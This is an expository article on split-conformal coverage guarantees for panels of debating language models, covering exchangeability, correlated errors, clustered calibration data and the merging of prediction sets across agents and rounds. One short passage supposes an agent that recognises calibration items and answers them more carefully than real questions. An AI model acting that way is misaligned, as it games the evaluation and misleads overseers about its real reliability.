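# Split-Conformal Coverage Guarantees for Multi-Agent Answers and the Exchangeability They Require

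## How a panel's answers become a set with a coverage guarantee

Split-conformal prediction is a statistical procedure that turns a predictive model's output into a set of possible answers. The user chooses a probability beforehand, such as 90%, and the set contains the correct answer with at least that probability, provided that new questions resemble the ones used to tune the procedure. The procedure needs nothing from the model except its output, so it works for a single image classifier and for several large language models that debate a question and pool their answers.

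An *agent* here is one language model, or one call to a model, that contributes an answer or a list of probabilities. A *panel* is several agents whose outputs are combined into one answer by some rule, with or without debate between them. Panels often end in unanimity, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because agents can share a mistake from the start or argue one another into a new one. In *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), three models debated multiple-choice exam questions, and 23.9% of the questions on which they initially disagreed ended in a unanimous wrong answer. Agents have *correlated errors* when they are wrong on the same questions more often than independent agents would be. A user who sees only the final answer cannot tell whether the agents agreed on a correct answer or a wrong one.

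Conformal calibration uses questions with known answers to measure how poorly the panel tends to rate the correct option. It then uses that measurement to determine how many options to keep for a new question, without making the panel more accurate.

### The procedure

An *item* is one question and its correct answer. The *pipeline* is everything that turns a question into the panel's output: the models, their prompts, the number of rounds, the order in which agents speak, and the combination rule. The user has to freeze all of it before calibration.

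The procedure works best with numbers, since a bare vote ranks the options only coarsely. Many commercial models do not expose their internal probabilities, so Wang and colleagues ask each agent to write down a probability for every option. Their code clips the numbers to the range from 0 to 1, rescales them to sum to 1, and substitutes equal probabilities when it cannot parse a reply. (These repairs belong to the pipeline too.) The *pooled probability* of an option is the average of what the agents give it:

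P(y | x) = (1/N) · Σᵢ πᵢ(y | x)

Here x is the question, y is an option, N is the number of agents and πᵢ(y | x) is the probability agent i gives to option y. Statisticians call this average a linear opinion pool. It allows unequal weights, but learning them would take extra labelled data, and Wang and colleagues keep them equal. An agent that gives an option a probability of 0.99 adds more to its average than one that gives it 0.60, whereas a majority vote would count both agents equally.

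A *nonconformity score* is a number that is high when an answer fits the panel's output badly. For multiple-choice questions the usual choice is one minus the pooled probability, s(x, y) = 1 − P(y | x). The rest is sorting and counting:

1. Set aside n items with known answers that played no part in building or tuning the pipeline. These form the *calibration set*.
2. Run the pipeline on each of them and record the score of the correct answer. The scores of the wrong options play no role.
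3. Choose α, the share of misses to allow (0.10 for a 90% guarantee). Sort the n scores from low to high and take the one at position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the *threshold*, written q̂.
4. For a new question, run the same pipeline, score every option, and keep each option whose score is at or below q̂. The options that remain form the *prediction set*. Keeping scores up to q̂ is the same as keeping pooled probabilities of at least 1 − q̂.

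The formula uses n+1 because the new item counts as one more draw alongside the n calibration items. With too few calibration items, the position in step 3 exceeds n, so no calibration score is high enough and the set must include every option. Avoiding this takes at least 9 items at α = 0.10 and at least 19 at α = 0.05. Nearly all the computation goes into running the panel. Three agents in four rounds make 12 model calls per question, so 500 calibration items take 6,000 calls.

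*Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of methods for combining predictors. Score-level methods merge the scores before calibration, while set-level methods calibrate each predictor separately and merge the finished sets. The pooled panel is among the simplest score-level methods, because one minus the average of the agents' probabilities equals the average of their separate scores. In *Conformal Prediction for Ensembles*, Ochoa Rivera, Patel and Tewari (2024) argue for merging scores on the ground that merging finished sets discards information that could have made the final set smaller.

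### A worked example

Suppose a user has n = 19 calibration items and wants α = 0.10. The threshold is the 18th smallest of the 19 scores, because ⌈20 × 0.90⌉ = 18. If that score is 0.78, the panel keeps every option with a pooled probability of at least 1 − 0.78 = 0.22.

Now three agents answer a new question with options A to D:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
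| Agent 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Agent 3 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Pooled probability | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Score | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0.933 | 0.933 |

A and B have scores below 0.78, and C and D have scores above it, so the prediction set is {A, B}. A majority vote would have returned A, two to one, without showing the user that the third agent's confidence in B cancels A's lead.

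Unanimity does not guarantee a short set either. If all three agents had written (0.65, 0.25, 0.05, 0.05), they would all favour A, but the set would still be {A, B}. If all three had put 0.94 on A, the set would be {A} even if A were wrong, because the procedure cannot detect a confident mistake that the agents share on an individual question.

The guarantee requires no trust in the agents because such mistakes also raise the scores in the calibration set. When the whole panel backs a wrong option on a calibration item, the correct answer gets a score close to 1. In the example, one of the 19 scores can lie above the threshold without affecting it. But if the panel had made three confident mistakes, with scores of 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97, the 18th smallest score would be 0.96. An option would then need a pooled probability of only 0.04 to be included, and the set for the new question would contain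 all four options. A panel that is often confidently wrong therefore produces large, uninformative sets.

### What users do with the set

Wang and colleagues choose the system's action by the size of the set. If the set is a *singleton*, meaning it has exactly one answer, the system acts on that answer by itself. If the set has several answers, the system doesn't act on them and instead passes the item to a human with the surviving options as a shortlist, which is called *escalation*. If the set is empty, the item is treated as an anomaly and gets a full manual review. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets the three outcomes similarly, with one label indicating confidence, several indicating uncertainty, and none indicating an input too unusual for any class.

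That last interpretation needs care with pooled probabilities. The probabilities of four options sum to 1, so the highest is at least 0.25, and no set can be empty under the example's cut-off of 0.22. For K options, empty sets are possible only when the threshold is below 1 − 1/K, which happens when the panel does well on the calibration items. This happened in mathematics for Wang and colleagues, whose threshold after the last round was 0.126 with ten options per question and α = 0.10. An option therefore needed a pooled probability of at least 0.874, so no set could contain two options, and the average set size of 0.98 implies that about 2% of the sets were empty.

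The pool from the worked example, split evenly between two answers at 0.433 each, would have produced an empty set under that threshold because the agents disagreed. With a higher threshold, the same disagreement yields a two-answer shortlist. An empty set is therefore a good reason to involve a human, but it doesn't show that the question is abnormal. It also leaves the human without a shortlist, so a user who plans to escalate the hard cases may get more help from a smaller α, which raises the threshold.

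### What the guarantee covers

*Coverage* is the share of items whose prediction set contains the correct answer, and *miscoverage* is the share whose set does not. The *certificate* is the statement that, under stated assumptions, the prediction set contains the correct answer with probability at least 1 − α. The central assumption is *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the calibration items and the new item does not change their joint distribution. Random draws from one collection of questions are exchangeable (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). The new item's score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, and the proof relies on this. A *distribution shift* is a difference between calibration and use in the questions, the answers or the way the panel scores them, and it can invalidate the guarantee.

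The coverage guarantee does not assume that the agents are honest, independent or skilled, so a useless panel gets the same guarantee as a good one. If the scores were pure noise, the procedure would still reach its target by keeping a random selection of options, about nine out of ten at α = 0.10. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) uses the noise case to make the general point that the calibration step makes the sets valid, while their usefulness depends almost entirely on the score.

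The promised 90% is *marginal coverage*, an average over both the random draw of calibration items and the random choice of the next question. Suppose a user repeatedly draws 19 fresh items, computes the threshold, and checks whether the set for one new question contains the correct answer. Over many repetitions, at least 90% of the checks succeed. This does not imply that the set {A, B} above has a 90% chance of containing the correct answer to its particular question, which may be far harder than average.

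Marginal coverage also doesn't guarantee *conditional coverage*, which is coverage within a group of items, such as one school subject or the hard questions. Angelopoulos and Bates give an extreme example in which one group makes up 90% of the population and another makes up 10%. If the sets always contain the truth for the large group and never for the small one, marginal coverage is exactly 90% and the guarantee holds. The score used here has a milder form of this problem. It gives the smallest sets on average, but they say it tends to cover hard groups too rarely and easy ones more often than necessary.

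Singletons matter most in practice because a system acts on them without review, but the certificate includes no accuracy figure for them. Suppose that, at α = 0.10, 100 of 1,000 sets miss the correct answer, and that the 600 sets with several answers all contain it. The 100 misses are then all among the 400 singletons, so a quarter of the automatic answers are wrong even though coverage is 90%, as promised. Real panels may do much better, but showing this requires measuring their accuracy on singletons.

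A user who wants to limit errors among the automatic answers has to calibrate for that error rate directly. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a method for classifiers that may abstain. It selects a confidence cut-off above which accuracy reaches 1 − α, except with a small probability that the user also sets. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) has the same goal for a language model that returns one response or none. For debating panels, *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) proposes fixing a budget of wrong actions in advance. It distinguishes this aim from that of conformal methods, which it says target coverage rather than correctness.

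### Origins

According to Angelopoulos and Bates, Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed conformal prediction between 1996 and 1999. Glenn Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" in 2003 while working with Vovk and Gammerman on *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005), which set out the theory. The early methods had to restart all computations for every new example. *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression* (Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues, 2002) avoided this by splitting the data, using one part to train the model once and the other as the calibration set. This made the predictions slightly less informative. The paper tested the method on Boston house prices. *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2023) applied the split form to LLaMA-13B, an open model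 from Meta, with one minus the probability as the score. It averaged the probabilities from ten different prompts, so in the terms used here its single model formed a panel of ten calls. A 2024 system called Debate-as-Optimization used conformal prediction as a filter inside a debate, but it shrank the threshold from round to round, which Wang and colleagues note falls outside the standard guarantee. Their own 2026 method leaves the debate unchanged and calibrates afterwards. In the version for the International Conference on Machine Learning, they base this choice on the premise that the output of the whole pipeline needs calibration and the individual agents do not.

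## What has to be exchangeable, and why the guarantee then holds

The proof of the coverage guarantee is a short argument about ranks. It requires the items to be exchangeable, each taken together with everything the pipeline does to it. The agents on a panel don't have to be exchangeable with one another, and they can depend on one another in any way.

### The proof by ranks

Write Z₁, …, Zₙ for the calibration items and Zₙ₊₁ for the new item. In symbols, exchangeability means that, for every reordering σ of the numbers 1 to n+1,

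(Z₁, …, Zₙ₊₁) and (Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(n+1)) have the same joint distribution.

Let S₁, …, Sₙ₊₁ be the scores of the correct answers. We cannot compute Sₙ₊₁ at the time of use because we do not yet know the correct answer to the new question, but the proof only needs Sₙ₊₁ to have a definite value, which it does. Assume for now that the scores are also exchangeable and that no two are equal. Let k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ be the position of the threshold q̂ in the sorted calibration scores, with n large enough that k ≤ n.

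1. The prediction set contains the correct answer exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q̂, by construction.
2. Since q̂ is the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores, Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q̂ holds exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is among the k smallest of all n+1 scores.
3. Sₙ₊₁ is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n+1, so it is among the k smallest with probability k/(n+1). **This is the only line that uses exchangeability.**
4. Rounding up adds less than 1, so k is at least (n+1)(1−α) and less than (n+1)(1−α) + 1. Dividing by n+1 gives

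1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the correct answer) < 1 − α + 1/(n+1).

Line 2 is true of any list of distinct numbers. If Sₙ₊₁ has rank k or lower, at most k−1 calibration scores lie below it, so q̂, the k-th smallest calibration score, lies above it. If its rank is higher than k, at least k calibration scores lie below it, including q̂. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a version that also allows ties and call it the replacement lemma.

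Line 3 follows from symmetry. For any rank r, exactly one of the n+1 scores has that rank. Swapping the new item with calibration item i leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so Sₙ₊₁ is as likely to have rank r as Sᵢ is. The n+1 probabilities are therefore equal and sum to 1, so each is 1/(n+1). *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) gives the same argument, with the intuition that the new point has no special status among the calibration points.

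The exact coverage k/(n+1) depends a little on rounding. With α = 0.10, it is 18/20 (exactly 90%) for 19 calibration items, 24/26 (about 92.3%) for 25, and 451/501 (about 90.02%) for 500. The upper bound matters because it rules out sets that reach 90% trivially by covering nearly everything.

Ties leave the lower bound intact, since every answer that scores exactly q̂ stays in the set, but they can break the upper bound. Angelopoulos and Bates therefore state the upper bound only for continuous scores. Suppose answers are scored only by the votes of a three-agent panel, and the correct answer gets three votes on 70% of items, two on 15%, one on 10% and none on 5%. A threshold of two votes covers 85% of items, and a threshold of one vote covers 95%, so meeting any target between those levels means covering 95%. Ties also occur when scores are probabilities. Fermanian, Hebiri and Salmon, in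 *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation*, found many scores at or near 0 and 1 when they ran an overconfident classifier on simulated data. Kuchibhotla (2020), in *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests*, breaks ties by adding a tiny random number to every score before ranking. This restores uniform ranks, but chance then decides whether an answer exactly at the threshold enters the set.

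### The panel as one scoring function

The proof assumed exchangeable scores, but a user can only arrange for exchangeable items and then score them all the same way. By the criterion Kuchibhotla presents, a transformation preserves exchangeability if shuffling its outputs gives the same result as applying it to suitably shuffled inputs. Running one fixed function on each item separately meets this criterion, because shuffling the items shuffles the scores in the same way.

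For a panel, that function is the whole pipeline together with the scoring of the correct answer. It may be random, as when models sample their words. Then Sᵢ = s(Zᵢ, Uᵢ), where Uᵢ is all the randomness in run i, and the argument still holds if each run draws its own Uᵢ from the same distribution, independently of the items and the other runs.

In a grid with one row per item and one column per agent, exchangeability concerns the order of the rows. The proof does not require the agents to be similar, independent of each other, or calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. One agent can be far weaker than the rest, another can copy its neighbour, and a third can answer every chemistry question falsely. Agents may also persuade one another during the debate. The function s includes all of this behaviour, so it affects the calibration scores as well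 as the new score.

The argument fails if an agent recognises the calibration items, say because the user took them from a published exam, and answers them more carefully than new questions. The pipeline is then no longer one function, because it applies one rule to the first n items and another to the last. The certificate therefore depends on each agent following the same rule for calibration items and new questions.

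### Calibrating the combined output

A threshold computed from single agents' calibration scores is not valid for the panel's average score, because the average of several scores has a different distribution from a single score.

Suppose each of three agents gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 on 92% of questions and 0.05 on the other 8%, and an answer's score is one minus its probability. A large calibration set built from a single agent's scores puts the 90% threshold at 0.05. If the agents fail independently, all three do well on only 0.92³ ≈ 78% of questions. On the rest, the panel's average score is at least 0.35, so the prediction set misses the correct answer and coverage is 78%. If the agents always fail on the same questions, the average equals the single score and coverage stays at 92%. Coverage therefore depends on how the agents' failures are related, and independence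 is the harmful case. Calibrating on the panel's average scores removes the problem. With independent failures, the threshold rises to 0.35 and coverage to about 98%, which exceeds 90% because of ties.

Fermanian and colleagues found the opposite error. Their motivating case is Pl@ntNet, an app that lets users submit several photographs of one plant. Using simulated data with ten classes and a classifier that was right 49% of the time, they tested the shortcut of applying thresholds from single observations to averaged scores. The sets covered the true class too often and grew with the number of observations, when they should have shrunk. A likely reason is that averaging pulls scores away from the extremes, so wrong classes also fall below the high threshold set from single observations. Together with the example above, this means that a user can't predict even the direction of the error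 without knowing the score distributions.

A second simple approach also averages the calibration observations in groups of m. This restores exchangeability but leaves only about n/m calibration points. In their simulation, this worked for small m. On a real collection of plant photographs, the method set a separate threshold for each species but had too few groups per species, and the average prediction set contained 646 of the 688 species. A panel of language models mostly avoids this loss of calibration points because the user can put every calibration question to every agent. The n questions then still give n panel scores, and only the number of model calls goes up.

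### Shared causes of error and de Finetti's theorem

Agents that learned from the same texts may repeat the same mistake on many questions. The calibration items are then no longer independent, but that alone does not make the guarantee fail.

Kuchibhotla gives the relevant example. Let Wᵢ = f(Xᵢ, Z), where the Xᵢ are independent draws from one distribution and Z is a random quantity, independent of them, that all the Wᵢ have in common. The Wᵢ depend on each other through Z. They are exchangeable all the same, because once Z has a definite value they are independent draws from one distribution and their order carries no information. Averaging over the possible values of Z doesn't change that. De Finetti's theorem adds the converse for infinite sequences: every exchangeable sequence behaves like independent draws from one distribution that chance picked beforehand. (It can fail for finite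 sequences. Drawing questions from a benchmark until none are left gives an exchangeable order, but the last question is certain once the others are out. The rank proof covers such cases anyway, since it never uses the theorem.)

In a panel, Xᵢ is the item plus the randomness in its own run. Z is whatever stays the same across the calibration items and the new one, such as a badly written prompt or an error in a reference work that all the models learned from. The agents' tendency to err together on a given question is part of f. When Z is fixed, the scores are independent draws from one distribution, so coverage is at least 1−α for each value of Z separately.

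For example, three agents might look up facts in a shared database, with Z indicating whether the database is current. The panel is confidently wrong on 5% of questions when the database is current and on 20% when it is out of date. In both cases, the correct answer's score is near 1 when the panel is confidently wrong and low otherwise.

| Database at calibration | Database in use | Result at α = 0.10, with many calibration items |
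|---|---|---|
| Current | Current | Coverage of at least about 90%, small sets |
| Out of date | Out of date | Coverage of at least about 90%, large sets |
| Current | Out of date | Coverage of at most about 80% |
| Out of date | Current | Coverage above 90%, needlessly large sets |

In the second row, the errors also raise the threshold, which preserves coverage. In the third row, the threshold comes from a period when only 5% of scores were high, so the additional errors all fall outside the sets. A shared cause of error can reduce marginal coverage if it appears after calibration, but not if it is present throughout.

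Coverage can fail even if the cause follows the same distribution at both times. For example, some condition of the day, such as the load on the provider's servers, might completely determine the score. If all calibration items come from one day, their scores are identical. If the new question comes from another day that is no better or worse on average, each score considered alone has the same distribution. But the new day's score exceeds the old day's half of the time, so coverage is 50%. As Kuchibhotla notes, identical distributions are necessary but not sufficient for exchangeability.

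### Conditions a user has to meet

De Finetti's picture gives a practical test for anything that affects the score. The user can check whether it is set anew for each item by the same rule or stays constant through calibration and use. If neither holds, the certificate is in doubt. Six conditions follow for panels.

The calibration questions have to come from the same source as the questions in use. A company might calibrate on old cases with known answers, but if its staff recorded answers only for cases they had reviewed by hand, those cases are probably harder than average. Similarly, if a benchmark file is sorted by subject, someone who takes the first 500 rows may calibrate on algebra questions and then deploy the system on law questions.

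The models, prompts, number of agents and number of rounds have to stay the same between calibration and use. If a user calibrates a panel of five and one provider later withdraws its model, the average runs over four, which breaks this condition. Occasional time-outs do no harm if agents drop out at random and equally often during calibration and use, because the dropouts are then part of the random function s. A fixed rule for ending a debate early is also harmless if it was applied to the calibration items too. A silent model update by a provider is the hardest failure to notice, because the user's own code does not change.

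The guarantee requires that no one use the calibration items to tune weights, prompts or scores. If a user picks the agent weights that work best on the calibration set, the panel will fit those items better than new ones. The calibration scores will then be too low, and so will the threshold set from them. Angelopoulos and colleagues give this reason for not calibrating on data that the model has already learned from. Kuchibhotla gives a simpler example, in which someone subtracts the average of the first n−1 values from all n values. With ten independent calibration values of variance 1, the subtraction lowers the variance of each to 0.9 and raises the variance of the new value to 1.1. Even learning only an average from the calibration data therefore makes the new value differ systematically from the calibration values.

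Development data can come from the same collection as the calibration data if the two are kept separate. Angelopoulos and colleagues require the calibration items and the new item to be exchangeable given whatever data built the score. This holds when a user shuffles one collection and divides it into a development part, a calibration part and new items. Marques F. (2023) proves this in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* by considering only the reorderings that leave the development data in place. A language model's training data are also development data, so if the provider trained the model on a public benchmark that the user then takes for calibration, the calibration items have already been used in development. Full conformal prediction, the older form of the method, uses all items for fitting, but it refits for each candidate answer, so a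 question with ten options would require ten rounds of tuning.

Agents must not carry memory from one item to the next. Some systems keep a shared notebook of lessons learned, and a user may let the agents see the correct answer after each calibration item. The score of item 300 then depends on the 299 items before it. The new item always comes last, when the notebook is fullest, so it is not treated the same way as the calibration items. If the notes help, the sets will probably be larger than necessary, and if the notes contain a false lesson, coverage may drop. The user can avoid both problems by freezing the notebook before calibration and clearing every conversation between items.

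The rule that decides which answer is correct has to stay the same between calibration and deployment. The guarantee does not carry over if, for example, graders accept a correct free-text answer in any wording during calibration, but a program accepts only an exact match in deployment. Similarly, if 5% of the entries in the calibration key are wrong, the guarantee applies to the answer that such a key would give, not to the true answer.

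Finally, the user has to fix α and the rule for the threshold before seeing the results, because k is a fixed number in the proof. If the user instead raises α for each question until only one answer remains, the set always consists of the panel's top-ranked answer, and coverage is the panel's accuracy, whatever α the user reports. Comparing several panels on the calibration set and keeping the one with the smallest sets is a milder form of the same mistake.

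A user can control most of these points by writing the pipeline down and freezing it. The source of the questions is harder to control, because future questions are not drawn at random from a file. The loss of coverage from a violation depends on how much it changes the scores, and small departures may not matter much.

### Several questions on one document

Calibration items often come in clusters. A user might write ten questions about each of 50 contracts, which makes 500 items. If a contract is badly scanned, the panel may fail on all ten questions about it.

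When several questions concern the same contract, exchangeability depends on which contract the new question is about. If the user shuffles the questions from a fixed set of contracts and holds some out at random, the items are exchangeable despite the clusters, and the certificate covers further questions about those contracts. Exchangeability fails for a question about a new contract. Two calibration questions may share a contract, but the new question shares its contract with none of them, so swapping it with a calibration question changes the joint distribution.

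In an extreme case, the document determines the score completely, so all ten of its questions score the same. Five documents then give 50 calibration items, and the threshold at α = 0.10 is the 46th smallest score, which is the score of the worst document. A sixth document is worse than the other five with probability 1/6, so coverage is 83%. The guarantee at α = 0.10 needs at least nine exchangeable units, and the 50 items contain only five. With many documents this loss of coverage becomes small, but the threshold still varies more between calibration sets than it would with 500 separate items.

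A user can reasonably assume *hierarchical exchangeability* here, which means that the documents are exchangeable with one another and so are the questions within each document. The simplest valid procedure is to pick one question at random from each document and calibrate on those. With K documents this gives K scores, and the rank proof applies unchanged to a random question from a new document.

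Another method keeps all the questions by weighting them. It gives each calibration document a total weight of 1/(K+1), divided equally among that document's questions, and puts the remaining 1/(K+1) on an infinitely high score that stands in for the new document. The threshold is the lowest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1−α. If the user also knew the scores in the new document, the new score would be like a random draw from the full collection, made by picking one of the K+1 documents at random and then a random question within it. Such a draw falls at or below the weighted threshold for the full collection with probability at least 1−α. Replacing the new document's scores with infinity can't lower the threshold, so coverage can't fall below the target. For α = 0.10, the procedure again needs nine calibration documents before it can exclude any answer.

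Fermanian and colleagues provide some evidence that clustering matters outside such constructed cases. Their method computes a *conformal p-value* for each photograph, roughly the share of calibration scores at least as high as that photograph's score, and combines these values. It assumes that several photographs of one plant behave like photographs of different plants of the same species. When the researchers grouped photographs of a species at random, which makes the assumption hold, coverage was at least 90%. When they used the groups that people had submitted together, the coverage of the p-value methods fell clearly. Photographs of one plant resemble each other, so a single unrepresentative plant counts as separate pieces of evidence against the correct species. Majority voting maintained coverage better, but its prediction sets were larger.

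This experiment concerns plants, and its clusters are in the new input, whereas the contracts cluster in the calibration set. Its results for large groups are also less precise, because the number of test groups fell from 4,102 for single photographs to 112 for groups of ten. But the mistake in both cases is counting related observations as if they were separate.

### Whole trajectories as units

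When agents plan, use tools and send each other messages, one task produces a long sequence of steps, called a *trajectory*. A user with nine recorded runs of 50 steps each may want to calibrate on all 450 steps. The steps in a run form a cluster, like the questions on one contract, but they are not exchangeable even within that cluster. Step 20 responds to the previous 19, so shuffling the steps would produce a sequence that no run could generate. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) lists the failure of exchangeability across such steps as a limitation of conformal sets for agents. It also points out that only runs that last long enough have late steps, so the set of runs supplying steps changes as the step number increases.

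Even accurate confidence figures for single steps would not determine how often the whole run succeeds. Lin and colleagues prove this with a two-step agent whose steps each succeed half the time, so a stated confidence of 50% is accurate at each step. If one coin toss makes both steps succeed or fail together, the run succeeds with probability 1/2. If the toss makes exactly one step succeed, the run never succeeds. Multiplying the confidences gives 1/4, which is wrong in both cases. They study whether stated confidence matches the success rate, which is a different property from conformal coverage, but dependence between steps causes the same problem for both.

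The solution is to treat the complete trajectory as one item. Feng, Sui and colleagues (2026) do this for failed multi-agent runs in *Conformal Agent Error Attribution*. The "question" is the entire record of a run, and the "correct answer" is the decisive error, which they define as the earliest error from which the system can't recover. The steps are the answer options. A scoring method, such as a language model judge, rates how likely a stretch of the record is to contain the error. One of their algorithms removes steps from the beginning until the rating of what remains is at or below the calibrated threshold, then returns the remaining stretch as the prediction set.

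Their coverage theorem uses the rank proof above, with trajectories in place of exam questions, and has the same bounds of 1−α and 1−α+1/(n+1), where n is the number of failed runs in which someone has marked the decisive error. The steps within a run may depend on each other in any way, just as agents within a panel may. A debate can also be treated as one unit, so that each finished debate gives one calibration score, however many rounds and messages it took.

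## Combining several certificates across agents or debate rounds

The coverage proof must account for dependence between agents when the user merges their finished prediction sets, but not when the user calibrates the panel's pooled output. Sometimes merging is the only option. For example, three hospitals might each calibrate an agent on private patient records and share only the resulting sets, so nobody can calibrate the combination. Gasparin and Ramdas (2024), in *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote*, study this situation, in which the agents' data overlap in unknown ways and the person combining the sets sees nothing else. The same problem arises across debate rounds, because four rounds can produce four sets and the system acts on only one.

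### Union, intersection and majority vote

Suppose K agents each produce a set for the same question, and each set contains the correct answer with probability at least 1−α. The expected number of sets that miss the correct answer is then at most Kα, no matter how the agents depend on one another, because expectations add even when the misses are dependent.

The *union* keeps every answer that appears in at least one set. It misses the correct answer only if all K sets miss it, which is no more likely than the first set missing it, so coverage is at least 1−α.

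The *intersection* keeps only the answers that appear in all the sets, so it loses the correct answer if any set misses it. The probability of at least one miss is at most the sum of the K miss probabilities, each at most α, so coverage is at least 1−Kα.

The *majority vote* keeps the answers that appear in more than half of the sets. It misses the correct answer when M, the number of sets that miss it, is at least K/2. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean m reaches c with probability at most m/c, since otherwise those cases alone would push the mean above m. M has mean Kα, so it reaches K/2 with probability at most 2α, and coverage is at least 1−2α. Angelopoulos and colleagues take this as basic reassurance that voting cannot reduce coverage dramatically.

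Gasparin and Ramdas note a slightly better bound when the number of agents, K, is odd. The vote then fails only if at least (K+1)/2 sets miss, so the probability of a miss is at most 2αK/(K+1). For three agents at α = 0.10, this bound is 15%.

| Coverage for K = 3, α = 0.10 | Independent misses | Identical misses | Worst case for this rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 99.9% | 90% | 90% |
| Majority vote | 97.2% | 90% | 85% |
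| Intersection | 72.9% | 90% | 70% |

If the agents miss independently, at least two of the three miss with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, which gives the 97.2%. The 85% occurs when exactly two agents miss together on 15% of questions, 5% for each of the three possible pairs, and no agent misses on the rest. Each agent belongs to two pairs, so it misses on 10% of questions, consistent with its 90% guarantee, but whenever it misses, a second agent does too and they outvote the third.

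Coverage can be higher when agents' misses are more correlated. In that worst case, the correlation between any two agents' misses is 0.44, and coverage is lower than when the misses are identical and the correlation is 1. The same pairwise correlation can also give different coverage. If all three agents miss together on 5% of questions and each misses alone on another 5%, the correlation is again 0.44, but the majority vote covers 95%. To work out the majority vote's coverage, a user who knows how often each pair of agents misses together also needs to know how often all three do.

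Wrongly assuming independence can leave coverage well below its target. *Majority vote ensembles of conformal predictors* (Cherubin, 2018) shows how to set the level of independent predictors so that their majority vote meets a target, and also gives an error bound for correlated ones. Three independent agents could each miss 19.6% of the time and their vote would still cover 90%. With the same individual miss rates, coverage would be 80.4% if they all missed on the same questions, and 70.6% in the worst case. Agents that answer the same questions are unlikely to be independent, because a hard question tends to be hard for all of them.

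The safe correction, used by Fermanian and colleagues, is to run every set at α/2, which brings the guarantee for the vote back to 1−α. At α = 0.10, each agent then needs at least 19 calibration items before it can exclude any answer, compared with 9 without the correction.

Full 1−α coverage is also possible with the original sets. Ochoa Rivera and colleagues describe a variant that draws the required share of votes at random between 0 and 1. With three agents, this means choosing the union, the majority vote or the intersection with probability 1/3 each. The union misses the correct answer when all three sets miss it, the majority vote when at least two do, and the intersection when at least one does. The average of the three failure probabilities is the expected number of sets that miss, divided by 3, which is at most α. However, the same three sets can give different results on different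 draws.

Another refinement requires the agents to be exchangeable, which is a different condition from exchangeable items. Repeated runs of one model, each calibrated in the same way, may produce sets whose order carries no information. For this case, Fermanian and colleagues report a rule from Gasparin and Ramdas that keeps an answer only if it wins the vote among the first two sets, the first three, and so on up to all K. The resulting set is never larger than the ordinary majority set and has the same guarantee.

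Votes can also have unequal weights. *Conformalized Super Learner* (2026) presents the weighted vote as a compromise between union and intersection. Giving one predictor all the weight returns that predictor's set. Markov's inequality still guarantees coverage of at least 1−2α if the weights sum to 1 and the user fixes them beforehand.

However, majority voting can produce a wider interval than picking an agent at random. In an example from Gasparin and Ramdas, three agents return nested intervals with widths 10, 8 and 3. The majority vote returns the interval of width 8, while picking an agent at random gives an average width of 7 and keeps coverage at 1−α. They also prove that the majority set is never more than twice the average size of the input sets. The majority set can also be empty, as when three agents return the singletons {A}, {B} and {C}.

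### Stopping a debate early

Suppose a user calibrates a separate threshold for each of four debate rounds at α = 0.05, so that each round's set covers the correct answer 95% of the time. To save model calls, the user ends the debate at the first round whose set contains a single answer. The 95% guarantee doesn't apply to that set, because the guarantee holds for a round chosen in advance and this rule chooses the round by looking at the sets.

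Stopping at the first singleton can select the rounds that are wrong. For example, suppose each of four rounds produces a wrong singleton on a different 5% of questions, and the other rounds' sets on those questions contain the correct answer and at least one wrong one. Each round misses only 5% of the time, but the debate stops at every wrong singleton, so the final sets miss 20% of the time.

Coverage is at least 80% under any stopping rule, because the set at the stopping round misses only if at least one of the four sets misses, which has probability at most 4 × 0.05. The same bound holds for an intersection of four sets. Real debates probably lose less coverage, since a panel that is wrong in round two is often still wrong in round three. If the misses fall on the same questions in every round, coverage stays at 95%. The user would have to measure the actual loss.

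Dividing the allowance among the rounds restores the guarantee. At α = 0.0125 per round, the four miss probabilities sum to at most 0.05. Each threshold then needs at least 79 calibration items instead of 19. With 79 items, the threshold is the highest score in the calibration set. If the panel is confidently wrong on 5% of questions, that score almost certainly comes from a confident mistake and is close to 1, so the sets keep nearly every option. More calibration items would not help, because a threshold that allows misses on only 1.25% of questions has to lie among the scores of those mistakes.

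It is usually better to make the stopping rule part of the pipeline, so that each calibration debate supplies one score from the round at which it stopped. The rank proof then applies at α = 0.05 with as few as 19 items. This works directly for a rule such as "stop when all agents agree". "Stop at the first singleton" depends on thresholds set on calibration items, so the user needs one group of items to set those thresholds and a separate group to calibrate the stopped output.

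### Robust Conformal Consensus

Calibrating again after the combination also works for merged sets when some labelled items are available. The idea predates language-model panels. *Combination of Inductive Mondrian Conformal Predictors* (Toccaceli and Gammerman, 2019) explored a general method for using a calibration set to recover validity after combination. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) applies the idea to language models that grade text.

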